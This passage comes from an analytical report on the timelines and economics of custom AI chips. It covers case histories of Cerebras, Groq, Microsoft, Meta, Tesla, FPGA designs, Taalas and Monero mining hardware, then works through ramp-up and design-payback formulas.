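| 2022 | Second generation delivered | $25 million |
| 2023 | Demand for AI rises after ChatGPT | $79 million |
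| August 2024 | Cloud service for inference opens | $290 million |
| December 2025 | OpenAI signs for 750 megawatts | $510 million |
| 2026 | Share sale; OpenAI and Amazon among the customers | about $950 million forecast |

Cerebras needed about four years to deliver its first systems, and it was nearly ten years old when a leading AI developer placed a large order. In their letter to investors, the founders write that GPUs were not yet the bottleneck in the early years and their product struggled to find a market. Even in 2024, one customer, the Emirati company G42, accounted for 85% of its revenue.

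Demand for Cerebras's systems grew when the company turned to inference. Memory speed limits decode, and Cerebras's memory is very fast. The company says its systems answer up to 15 times faster than leading GPU-based services. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that an OpenAI coding model generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras systems in February 2026. However, the memory is small for its cost, and the 8-bit weights of Llama 3 70B would not fit on one wafer.

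By the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras earned about twice as much revenue from cloud and other services as from hardware sales, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Customers eventually paid for the unusual memory speed of its hardware rather than its support for sparsity. A company that designs a chip for a new algorithm could likewise find that customers want it for other work.

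### Groq: a chip the compiler schedules

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded Groq in 2016. On a GPU, control circuits decide which thread runs next as a program runs, and memory takes a varying time to respond. Groq's chips omit most of those circuits. The compiler works out in advance which instruction runs on each clock cycle and where every number will be, including numbers moving between chips, so a program takes the same time on every run.

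This approach suits dense layers, whose sizes the compiler knows beforehand. It probably suits irregular algorithms poorly, because the compiler can't plan a memory access whose address depends on data that hasn't arrived yet. It also puts most of the difficulty into software, so the company needed a good compiler before the chip was of much use.

Groq used only on-chip memory, about 230 megabytes on its first chip. The design was very fast for each user, but storing the same Llama model would take about 300 of those chips.

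Groq had working silicon by 2020, when its engineers published speeds for an image classifier. Its early customers were mostly research laboratories and other specialist users. Wide demand came in early 2024, after the company put a chatbot demonstration online and people noticed how quickly it generated text. Groq had waited about four years for that demand, slightly longer than it had taken to build the chip.

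On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal worth $20 billion (w.media, *Nvidia licenses Groq's tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal*, 2026). Nvidia did not buy the company itself (TechRepublic, *Nvidia Licenses Groq AI Inference Technology in $20B Deal*). Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia.

Nvidia unveiled the Groq 3 chip in March 2026. According to 3DTested (2026), Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process, and it replaced a chip Nvidia had been developing itself. It has 512 megabytes of on-chip memory and handles decode alongside Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. In August Nvidia (2026) announced full production, with the cloud company Nebius as the first to adopt it. Nvidia says the system generated 3,400 tokens per second in one benchmark with an open model from Google, four times as fast as the nearest rival.

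Nvidia reached full production eight months after the licence, but Groq had chosen Samsung to make its 4-nanometre chips in 2023, so the work began at least two years before the deal. Nvidia probably sped up the later stages, since it already had the customers, racks and factory relationships that Groq lacked. An inventor with a proven chip might reach volume production sooner by licensing it to a large manufacturer than by building a supply chain alone.

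### Programmes that slipped, changed or stopped

Large technology companies have money and are guaranteed customers for their own chips, but they still miss deadlines. Microsoft planned to start mass-producing its second AI chip, code-named Braga, in 2025. In June of that year the schedule slipped by at least six months, into 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025).

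The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell* lists design changes, staff shortages and high turnover among the causes of the delay, and also mentions last-minute feature requests. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* identifies Braga as the chip Microsoft launched as Maia 200, and says OpenAI had reportedly demanded some of the changes.

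Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that AI models were running within days of the first packaged parts arriving, and that the company went from first silicon to the first rack in a data centre in less than half the time of comparable projects. Its engineers had tested the network, the cooling and much of the software beforehand. Microsoft announced the first deployment, in Iowa, in January 2026, when the chip's programming tools were still in preview. The two successors, Braga-R and Clea, have slipped further, to 2028 or later, according to GuruFocus' *Microsoft Recalibrates Its AI Chip Roadmap*.

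Meta's first MTIA chip worked well on small recommendation models but less well on large ones. TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* says Meta decided not to use it widely. TechInsights expected a successor in 2025, but the MTIA 2i was already running advertising models when Meta presented it in *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (April 2024).

Meta designed the MTIA 2i before ChatGPT set off the boom in large language models. When Coburn and colleagues tried Llama 3 8B on it, the chip processed prompts quickly enough but generated answers too slowly. It still handled several new recommendation models that Meta's researchers invented after the design freeze, because its programmable cores could run operations the designers had not foreseen.

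Meta now says it can ship a new chip roughly every six months. It does this by building chips from separate pieces of silicon, called chiplets, and upgrading one at a time. Several designs are in progress at once, so each can take longer than six months. But a news report on LexisNexis says Meta has struggled to make a chip for training large language models, and Dataconomy reports that Meta has signed a deal to rent Google's TPUs for developing new models.

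Tesla's Dojo had the longest gap between promise and result. Elon Musk spoke publicly in 2019 about a Tesla computer for training the company's driving software, and Tesla presented the chip for it in August 2021. In 2022 the company planned to finish its first full-size cluster in early 2023, but it gave July 2023 as the start of production. Musk disbanded the team in August 2025, then said in January 2026 that Tesla would start work on a later version, Dojo3.

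| Chip | Plan or announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Mass production in 2025 | First deployment announced January 2026 |
| Microsoft Braga-R and Clea | Successors to Maia 200 | Postponed to 2028 or later |
| Meta MTIA 1 | Unveiled 2023 | Never in wide use |
| Meta MTIA 2i | Successor expected 2025 | Running adverts by April 2024 |
| Meta MTIA 450 and 500 | Mass deployment in 2027 | Not yet due |
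| Tesla Dojo | First full cluster early 2023 | Production from July 2023; team disbanded August 2025 |

People who estimate chip timelines tend to cite Google's first TPU and Jalapeño, which are well known because they were fast. Of the first AI chips that Google, Meta and Tesla built for their own use, only Google's soon handled most of the work intended for it. Three chips are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the true rate may be lower because companies may have cancelled projects they never announced.

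A rough correction is to add the time that failed attempts would cost. If a successful project takes T months, a failed one wastes L months, and each attempt fails with probability q, then:

expected time = T + L × q / (1 − q)

If a successful attempt takes 30 months and a failed one takes 24 (both invented figures), the expected time to a working chip is 42 months when each attempt has a one-in-three chance of failure, and 54 months when the chance is one in two. These estimates are on the high side, because a second attempt would often go faster with the team and software already in place. A company that can afford two designs could also develop them in parallel and wait for the better one.

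### The arithmetic of a ramp

Chip counts can mislead when chips differ in size, and megawatts are a better measure. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but an MTIA 2i draws at most 85 watts. If Meta has 300,000 of them, they draw at most about 26 megawatts in total, less than a tenth of the 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips that OpenAI has discussed installing at one site. On Meta's recommendation models, 24 of the chips match eight GPUs, so 300,000 would do the work of about 100,000 GPUs.

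OpenAI's contract with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts in stages "through 2028", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Spread over three years, that requires production of about 21 megawatts a month. A Cerebras system holds one wafer and draws up to about 23 kilowatts, so that is roughly 900 wafers a month, or fewer if the contract's megawatts include other equipment. Broadcom forecasts more than one gigawatt of Jalapeño chips in 2027, which means at least 83 megawatts a month, or about 67,000 chips.

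These plans have not yet been carried out. Cerebras had about $26 billion of orders to fill at the end of September 2026. Filling them at its 2026 rate of revenue would take 27 years, so the company has to grow many times over to meet its contracts. It plans to more than triple revenue in 2027. OpenAI may end part or all of its contract if deliveries are late.

Production also starts slowly. Suppose it rises steadily from zero to a peak rate p over r months and then stays there. The time to install a fleet of size F is:

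time = F / p + r / 2

The formula applies if the fleet is still incomplete when production reaches its peak. If production takes 12 months to reach that peak, a one-gigawatt fleet takes 18 months to build at a peak of 83 megawatts a month, and four and a half years at a peak of 21.

The target can also move. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's computing at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. If a developer's total fleet starts at F₀ and grows by G a month, the time until the new chips make up a share s of it is:

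time = (s × F₀ + p × r / 2) / (p − s × G)

A hypothetical developer has 5 gigawatts of computing capacity and adds 300 megawatts a month, including the new chips. It wants the new chips to account for a fifth of its power use. If additions of the new chips peak at 83 megawatts a month, this takes more than five years. Doubling the peak shortens it to 19 months. With a peak of 21 megawatts a month, the new chips never reach a fifth, because they make up only 7% of what the developer adds.

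A chip designed for a new algorithm might not need a fifth of the fleet. If the hardware penalty is 10 and applies to power as well as cost, 100 megawatts of custom chips can do as much of the algorithm's work as a gigawatt of GPUs. The table shows how long it takes to match that gigawatt, counting from the first shipments and again assuming a 12-month rise to peak production:

| Hardware penalty | Custom chips needed | At 83 megawatts a month | At 21 megawatts a month |
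|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 667 MW | 14 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 500 MW | 12 months | 30 months |
| 10 | 100 MW | 5 months | 11 months |
| 60 | 17 MW | 2 months | 4 months |

With a penalty of 60, waiting for factory slots and power would hardly matter, and the months of kernel tuning that Meta needed would probably take longer than the ramp. With a penalty of 1.5 or 2, closer to the lead OpenAI reported for Jalapeño over Blackwell systems, the ramp could take another one to three years after the first chips ship.

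## Ways to avoid a full new chip design

A company can shorten the usual two to three years by starting from a chip that someone has already designed or made. It can load its own circuit into a reprogrammable chip, change a few layers of a finished design, or borrow a research chip. If the algorithm is simple enough, the company can also design a small chip from scratch in a few months.

### Reprogrammable chips

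A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can change after buying it. It contains a large grid of small memory cells that can imitate any simple logic circuit, along with multipliers, blocks of memory, and switches that connect them. A configuration file sets the cells and switches, so engineers can change the circuit without manufacturing a new chip.

Microsoft used FPGAs for AI at large scale in Project Brainwave, which it presented in 2017. Patel and Singh describe it as a service that ran neural networks in real time for Bing search and the Azure cloud on Intel's Stratix 10 FPGAs. Microsoft split each network across several chips so that the weights fit in on-chip memory and the service could answer each request immediately instead of waiting to fill a batch. Microsoft has since moved to its own custom accelerators, the Maia line.

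An FPGA removes the factory from the schedule, but engineers still have to design the circuit. According to Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlexLLM*, developing an accelerator often takes one to two years, and the RTL for a language model can exceed 100,000 lines. Their own system, which runs Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, took less than two months and about 1,000 lines of code. They built it as follows:

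1. They wrote a library of reusable modules in C++, such as linear layers, attention and softmax, which software translates into circuits.
2. For each phase of inference, they chose modules and set how many tokens and weights each one handles at once.
3. An optimiser picked the settings that gave the shortest running time within the FPGA's resources and memory bandwidth.
4. Design software placed the circuit on the chip and connected it.

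Prefill and decode each have their own circuit. Each circuit uses more than 65% of the FPGA's main logic blocks, so the two can't fit at the same time, but the board can switch between them in about 0.3 seconds.

The two months don't include the time spent building the library, which has more than 10,000 lines of code. The library consists of transformer parts, so an algorithm with operations it lacks would need new modules. In one modest test of this, Zhang and colleagues added a method that compresses a long prompt into short summaries and retrieves the relevant ones. The addition took one person about a week and used 7.5% of the chip, and most of it reused existing modules for attention and linear layers.

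This flexibility reduces raw speed. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the specifications of AMD's V80, a recent FPGA, next to those of Nvidia's A100 GPU. TSMC makes both on 7-nanometre processes.

| | V80 FPGA | A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (MHz) | 250 | 1,065 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 25 | 624 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 5.3 | 312 |
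| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 819 | about 2,000 |
| Peak power (watts) | 190 | 300 |

The FPGA is 25 to 59 times slower than the GPU at peak but only about 2.4 times behind in memory bandwidth, so FPGAs do best in decode, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Zhang and colleagues found their system 1.29 times as fast as an A100 and 3.14 times as energy-efficient when it ran on an older 16-nanometre FPGA, the U280. But the GPU ran the model in 16-bit numbers, while the FPGA used mostly 4-bit weights. That compression worsened the model's perplexity from 8.94 to 12.68. When the GPU also used 4-bit weights, the V80 came out ahead only on long answers, and its speeds are projected from the U280 results.

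With better software, GPUs have overtaken earlier FPGA designs. He et al. report that faster attention kernels and low-precision weights made an A100 2.38 times as fast on a 7-billion-weight Llama model. This made the GPU 2 to 6.37 times faster than the leading FPGA designs. They try to regain the lead for FPGAs by replacing arithmetic with memory look-ups, since FPGAs have a lot of on-chip memory. Before the model runs, software matches each pair of weights to one of 16 representative pairs. As the model runs, the chip matches each pair of inputs to one of 64 representative pairs, then reads the product of the two representative pairs from a table of 1,024 precomputed results.

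On a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion weights, this design was 1.46 times as fast as an A100 using 16-bit numbers and 1.21 times as fast as one using 8-bit numbers. Compared with an A100 using 4-bit weights, it was 1.10 times as fast during decode. It produced at least three times as many tokens per joule in all three cases. He and colleagues estimate that on a 32-billion-weight model it would reach only 0.8 times the speed of an A100 using 4-bit weights. The A100 is also three GPU generations old, and Nvidia's B200 has about ten times the V80's memory bandwidth.

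An FPGA could do better on an algorithm that GPUs handle badly. If a circuit on the V80 reached 60% of peak with 16-bit numbers, which is optimistic, it would perform about 3.2 trillion operations per second. An A100 matches that speed at 1% utilisation, and an H100 at 0.3%. The sparse kernels described earlier reached about 0.6% of peak, so the FPGA would be faster than an H100 only on an algorithm that suits the GPU even less. The FPGA would compare better on energy, although a mostly idle GPU also draws less than its peak power.

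The simulations of brain cortex described earlier fit this estimate. The GPU was about 6.5 times as fast as each of the 35 FPGA boards, though the boards used a third less energy per event.

FPGAs let a team start early, but they don't replace a custom chip. The team can run its algorithm on real hardware within months, find out which circuits matter, and keep revising the design while the algorithm changes. Engineers can then reuse much of that work in a custom chip by replacing the FPGA-specific parts of the design.

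### Changing two layers of a prepared chip

A factory builds a chip's transistors first and then adds the metal wiring above them in layers. In the early 2000s, some companies sold structured ASICs, which had a fixed set of transistors and circuit blocks and let each customer specify only some of the wiring. Customers paid for a few new masks instead of a full set, and the chips were usually faster than FPGAs but slower than fully custom chips.

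Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, has applied this idea to language models. Its first chip, the HC1, holds one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in its wiring. Two Taalas executives outline how it works in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), although they keep the details secret. The weights are stored in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose wiring pattern determines its contents. The company says that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. Ordinary on-chip memory holds the context of each conversation and any adapters, which are small adjustments to the model that a customer adds later.

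The HC1 never has to load the weights, which is the step that limits decode on other chips. It needs no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. The chip is made on TSMC's 6-nanometre process, draws about 200 watts and covers 815 square millimetres, about as much as a lithography machine can print at once.

*The path to ubiquitous AI* (Bajic), by Taalas's chief executive, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The company says this is nearly ten times as fast as the best competing service and 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. Taalas ran the tests itself, but it also put a public chatbot online. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026), software developer Simon Willison wrote that the chatbot was so fast that a video of it would have looked like a screenshot.

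The HC1's lead over a GPU is much smaller in total output than in speed for one user. In Qin's tests, an H100 running the same Llama model in FP8 served 64 requests at once at a combined 8,556 tokens per second. If 17,000 tokens per second is also the HC1's total output, it produces about twice as many tokens as that GPU. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the HC1's advantage per watt would be about sevenfold, or less if the GPU could produce more with a larger batch. The HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights also reduce the quality of its answers, as Bajic acknowledges. He blames the lack of a standard low-precision format when the design began. The second generation, HC2, uses standard 4-bit numbers.

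#### What the two months cover

Taalas says that a new model needs changes to only two of the chip's 100 or so layers, which takes about two months. The Next Platform reports that this covers the time from a model's weights to working cards. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that it covers only the time to tape-out, in which case manufacturing would take additional time.

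Two months to a working card is plausible if the factory prepares wafers in advance up to the first layer that changes, so that it only has to add the remaining layers when a new model arrives. Starting from a bare wafer, even the best factories would need about two months to make a 7-nanometre chip without EUV machines, which would leave no time for packaging and testing. Taalas has not said which method it uses.

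Taalas launched with a single model, so its launch did not show how quickly it could produce a chip for a second. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) cautioned in August that the two-month and speed figures came from the company and needed checking in production. Willison suspected a long lead time because the chip Taalas unveiled in February 2026 ran a model from July 2024. Taalas may have spent much of that gap building its first chip rather than adapting it to the model.

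#### Limits on size and cost

An HC1 holds about 8 billion weights, and an HC2 should hold about 20 billion. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 84 HC1s or 34 HC2s. Each chip would store a different part of the model, so it would presumably need its own two masks. Fully updating the model would mean replacing every chip, whereas a GPU owner only has to load a new file.

Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising the chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, a developer who had spent $1 billion on training would pay about $10 million to customise the chips. The ratio probably doesn't hold for a small experimental model, since a mask costs the same however much the model cost to train. The method suits a popular model that people will use for a year or more.

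#### Why it doesn't cover a new algorithm

The two changeable layers set the model's weights and can alter how data moves through the chip, but they can't add a type of circuit that the lower layers lack. The prepared design could therefore fit a new transformer with different weights or a moderately different arrangement of network layers, but not an algorithm that needs a different memory system or updates its weights as it runs. The chip also can't train the model, apart from the small adapters, because the weights are fixed in the wiring.

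If an algorithm needs a new base, creating that base takes a full design and fabrication cycle. Taalas launched its first product about two and a half years after it was founded, with 24 people and $30 million. If a new base took 30 months and each model took two more, the first model would arrive after 32 months and each later model would take two months. The method saves time from the second model onwards, so it helps an algorithm that has already succeeded and whose developers release new models often.

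AMD agreed to buy Taalas on 6 August 2026. AMD (2026) plans to add the technology to its accelerator roadmap and build systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that the purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. Futurum doubts that AMD will keep selling chips like the HC1, and thinks it may use the team and its automated tools to harden parts of a GPU for particular customers. That could make the method more practical for new algorithms, because a GPU with a small customisable area would still run everything else in software. The customisable area would still need to contain the right kinds of circuit.

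### Small chips for simple algorithms

Cryptocurrency mining shows how fast companies can make a new chip when the algorithm is short and fixed. To mine Monero, a computer repeatedly applies a scrambling function to the same data, changing one number, the nonce, each time until the result falls below a target. A mining chip runs only this function, so it needs no compiler or kernel library. Each chip also works alone, so it needs no fast links to other chips.

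Monero's original function, CryptoNight, used 2 megabytes of working memory per attempt to make custom chips unattractive. This did not keep them away. In March 2018 Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, announced the Antminer X3, and advertised 220,000 attempts per second at 550 watts. A high-end GPU of the time managed roughly 2,000 at 150 to 200 watts, so the hardware penalty in energy was about 30 to 40. Monero's developers wanted ordinary computers to remain competitive, so they changed the function four times:

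| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 April 2018 | A small alteration to CryptoNight, enough to make existing chips useless |
| 18 October 2018 | Added division, square roots and extra memory traffic |
| 9 March 2019 | Added a short random calculation that changes with every block of transactions |
| 30 November 2019 | Replaced CryptoNight with RandomX, which runs random programs |

The network's total mining speed fell by more than half after the first change. The best evidence that specialized machines returned quickly comes from the period after the second change, in October 2018. Mining speed rose sharply around the turn of the year, about ten or eleven weeks later. In February 2019 a pseudonymous analyst, MoneroCrusher, published a study of the nonces in recent Monero blocks. Ordinary mining software spreads nonces fairly evenly, but the nonces in these blocks clustered in certain ranges,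 as they would if many identical machines divided up the numbers in the same way. MoneroCrusher estimated that about 5,400 machines, each making 128,000 attempts per second, supplied more than 85% of the network's speed. When the developers changed the function again in March, the speed dropped by well over half.

The evidence is circumstantial, because no manufacturer announced such a machine. The nonce pattern and the sudden drop make it very likely that specialised hardware did most of the mining that winter, but they are weaker evidence that the hardware was a newly made chip. A large group of FPGAs could leave similar patterns, and their owners would also have needed time to write a new circuit after the March change.

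Even if the machines did contain new chips, ten or eleven weeks may understate the design time, because the code for the October change was public some weeks before it took effect. A more cautious estimate, counting from the code's publication, is three to four months. The designers could also reuse the memory and encryption circuits from earlier chips, and they may have left parts of the design adjustable because they knew Monero's developers planned regular changes. Ten or eleven weeks is still physically possible, since the best factories can finish a 28-nanometre chip in 32 to 40 days, which leaves about five weeks for everything else.

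Few AI algorithms are this simple. A useful model needs memory for its weights, software for many sizes of layer, and usually links between chips. The miners also needed no outside customers, since a machine earned money as soon as it produced correct answers. The comparison fits best when a new AI method depends on one small operation, such as a special kind of search or sampling, that a separate chip could do beside a GPU. The two chips would have to exchange little enough data that the transfers don't cancel the gain.

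Monero's final change was to RandomX, whose programs use the ordinary instructions of a general-purpose processor in an unpredictable order, so the best chip for it is close to a normal CPU. Bitmain did not announce a RandomX machine until 2023, and its advertised efficiency was not far ahead of that of good desktop processors. If a new AI algorithm uses a similarly unpredictable mix of operations, a custom chip for it may take years to appear because it would offer little advantage.

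### Research chips for brain-like networks

Chips for spiking networks already exist, so a spiking algorithm might not need a new design. Besides the SpiNNaker machines, the best-known examples are Intel's two Loihi chips, each with 128 small cores that store neuron states beside connection weights. A core works only when a spike arrives, so it can skip irregular zeros that a GPU would have to process.

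Intel presented the first Loihi in 2017, with about 130,000 neurons and 130 million connections. Loihi 2 followed in 2021 with up to a million neurons. Engineers can program how its neurons behave, and its spikes can carry numbers as well as signal that a neuron has fired. Researchers have used the chips to recognise gestures and smells, control robots and solve optimisation problems, mostly at small scale. In 2025 Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, replacing its matrix multiplications with simpler operations. They reported up to three times the throughput of a transformer on a small GPU for portable devices, at half the energy. That GPU is far slower than data-centre GPUs.

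Intel treats Loihi as a research project. It lends chips to partner laboratories or gives them remote access, rather than selling the chips in volume, and has not published how many it has made. Its two largest machines are Pohoiki Springs, with 768 first-generation chips, and Hala Point, with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, which Intel installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. Together they contain 1,920 chips, which is about one day's production of Jalapeño chips at Broadcom's forecast rate for 2027.

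A Loihi 2 chip also has too little memory for a large model. It stores up to 120 million connections, so the 8-billion-weight Llama model on Taalas's HC1 would need at least 67 chips if each connection held one weight. A model with 70 billion weights would need nearly 600, about half the chips in Hala Point.

The existing chips could save months at the research stage for an inventor with a spiking or similarly sparse algorithm. The inventor could measure the algorithm's speed and energy use on suitable hardware before anyone paid for a new chip, and learn how much worse it runs on GPUs. The results might still be misleading if the algorithm differed from what the chip's designers expected, as happened with SpiNNaker and the cortex model.

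Research chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 would save much less time on the way to volume deployment. Intel made Loihi 2 on an early version of its Intel 4 process, so a commercial chip would need a design suited to mass production, more memory, and probably faster links between chips. It would then have to go through verification, tape-out and manufacturing like any other new accelerator. Starting from Loihi 2's tested circuits and software might take some months off the design stages.

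## When it pays to build a chip for a new algorithm

The design, factory and supply times described so far start only when a company commits money. Google spent far longer deciding to build its first TPU than building it. A company has good reason to commit once it expects a chip to save more money than it costs to design.

### The payback calculation

The saving depends on three numbers. S is what a company would spend each year running the algorithm on GPUs. The cost advantage, g, is how many times cheaper the same work is on the custom chip, counting hardware and electricity but not the design. D is the one-off cost of the design. Then:

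yearly saving = S × (1 − 1/g)

payback time in years = D / yearly saving

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year running an algorithm, a custom chip can do the same work for a third of the cost, and designing the chip costs $500 million. Switching to the custom chip cuts annual spending to $667 million, so the company saves $1.33 billion a year and recovers the design cost in 4.5 months.

Those amount to 4.5 months of full use. If the company moves its work to the new chips steadily over a year, it recovers the money about 10 months after first deployment. On Jalapeño's schedule, about 29 months from first hiring to planned first deployment, the company would break even a little over three years after it started hiring.

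The table gives the payback time for other combinations, assuming full use and the same $500 million design cost:

| Yearly GPU spending | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 15 years | 7.5 years | 5.6 years | 5.1 years |
| $500 million | 3 years | 18 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| $2 billion | 9 months | 4.5 months | 3.3 months | 3.1 months |
| $10 billion | 1.8 months | 0.9 months | 0.7 months | 0.6 months |

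Once a custom chip has a threefold advantage over existing hardware, the amount a company spends on running the algorithm matters much more than any further advantage, because the company can't save more than it spends. If it spends only $100 million a year, even a 60-fold advantage won't pay back a $500 million chip within five years.

The formula also assumes that the company would otherwise run the new algorithm on GPUs. If an established method is cheaper on GPUs, a sensible company would use that until the chips arrived, so g has to be measured against its cost. In the earlier example, a job costs $6 with the new algorithm on GPUs, $4 with the established method and $2 on custom chips, so g falls from three to two.

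A chip can also pay for itself by lowering the price of other chips. According to The Decoder, OpenAI saw its first chip mainly as leverage in negotiations with suppliers. A company that spent $10 billion a year on GPUs would save $500 million of it if the prospect of a rival chip won a 5% discount, even if the company never installed any chips of its own.

### The two-for-two rule

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule of thumb called "two-for-two". A data centre of custom chips at least breaks even if the existing computing bill is more than twice the design cost and the chip at least halves the cost of each unit of work. In the paper's example, YouTube would easily meet the first condition if it spent $30 million a year converting videos between formats and a chip for the job cost $10 million to design.

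The rule is a special case of the payback formula. If yearly spending S is twice the design cost D and the advantage g is 2, the company saves exactly D a year and recovers its money in one year. The required advantage falls as spending rises (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, 2018). To recover the design cost within a year, g must be at least S/(S − D). A company that spends four times the design cost each year needs an advantage of only 1.33. If it spends less than the design cost, it can't recover its money in a year with any chip.

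Khazraee and colleagues also modelled the design cost itself. They added up engineers' pay, design software, licences for ready-made blocks, masks, packaging, and the circuit boards and software around the chip. These are their results for a neural-network chip on three manufacturing processes:

| Process | Masks | Total one-off cost | Cost advantage over an Nvidia K20X GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $3.3 million | 175-fold |
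| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $4.3 million | 397-fold |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $8.6 million | 989-fold |

The advantages come from modelled designs and are probably much too high. Google's first TPU, a real 28-nanometre chip, was about 15 times as fast as a GPU of its time. But the model shows why the newest process is often a poor choice. Moving from 40 to 28 nanometres adds about $1 million to the design cost and lowers the running cost from 0.57% of the GPU's to 0.25%, so it pays only if the work would have cost more than $326 million on GPUs. For a new algorithm, an older process also lets the company afford to replace the chip more often as the software changes.

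Khazraee and colleagues acknowledge that spending on an emerging application can be hard to estimate because there is no demand for it yet. For a new algorithm, S may be the least certain number in the calculation.

### What a design costs now

Leading-edge chips have become far more expensive to design. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip. Software accounts for about $314 million of the $725 million and verification for about $154 million. According to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, the estimate is for a company starting from scratch, with no design blocks to reuse. Industry sources in The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) put the cost of an advanced AI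 chip at roughly half a billion dollars.

Smaller projects cost much less. Digital Today reports a contract worth about $12.5 million for a 4-nanometre AI chip for use on customers' own premises. The chip company FuriosaAI is developing its third accelerator with Broadcom on a 2-nanometre process. TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026) gives an industry estimate of about 200 billion won (roughly $140 million) for that contract, with samples expected in the first half of 2028.

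The last column of the table shows how much a company would have to spend on GPUs each year for a chip with a threefold advantage to recover its design cost within a year.

| Design | One-off cost | GPU spending needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm chip for customers' premises | $12.5 million | $19 million |
| FuriosaAI's 2 nm accelerator | about $140 million | $210 million |
| Advanced AI chip (The Star) | about $500 million | $750 million |
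| Large 2 nm chip from scratch | $725 million | $1.1 billion |

The two contracts may leave out some of the customer's spending, such as its own engineers' pay, so the true range is probably narrower. Still, the choice of chip can change the required spending by a factor of ten or more. A company with an unproven algorithm could start with a modest chip and pay for a leading-edge one later.

### A moving target

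GPUs improve while engineers design the custom chip. If their performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, a cost advantage of g shrinks to g/1.3ᵗ after t years, unless the custom design advances too:

| Advantage at the start | After three years | Years until it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 60 | 27 | 15.6 |

In the $2 billion example, a chip that arrived three years late would save 27% of the bill instead of 67%. If the company's workload grew enough to keep the bill at $2 billion a year, the chip would pay for itself in 11 months of full use instead of 4.5. If the workload stayed the same, cheaper GPUs would cut the bill to $910 million, and payback would take two years.

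A company can limit the loss by designing for the process and memory that will be available when the chip ships. It can also release new generations, though it pays for each new design. A $500 million design every two years costs $250 million a year, which is affordable if the chips save $1.33 billion.

The 30% figure may be too high for an unusual algorithm. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that the cost per transistor had been nearly flat for several generations and is now rising at 2 nanometres. GPU makers therefore have to get more of their gains from features such as low-precision formats and larger matrix units, which do little for an algorithm that can't use the matrix units.

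Mainstream AI may also improve faster than GPUs do. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, speculates that designing models and chips together may be doubling the performance of generative AI about every 12 months. At that rate, mainstream AI would close a rival's threefold lead in about 19 months, less time than most companies need to build a chip.

### Hooker's argument

Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that the cost and duration of chip projects prevent some good ideas from being properly tested. Chip designers want a use that will last more than three years, so they build for models that already have paying customers. Unusual ideas run slowly on those chips, so researchers drop them, and the ideas never gain the customers that would justify a chip. Hooker cites a cost of $30 million to $80 million and a development time of two to three years for each new chip. Current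 cost estimates for large chips are several times higher, which strengthens the argument.

Deep neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers described backpropagation, the standard training method, in 1963 and reinvented it twice, and by 1989 they were using it to train convolutional networks. But CPUs moved data too slowly to train networks with many layers. Companies and laboratories built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many were designed for logic-based AI, and none sold well enough to pay for repeated redesigns. The field accepted deep networks only after researchers began using GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

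A more recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. No one knows whether they would have succeeded on better hardware, and Hooker accepts that such questions are difficult to answer.

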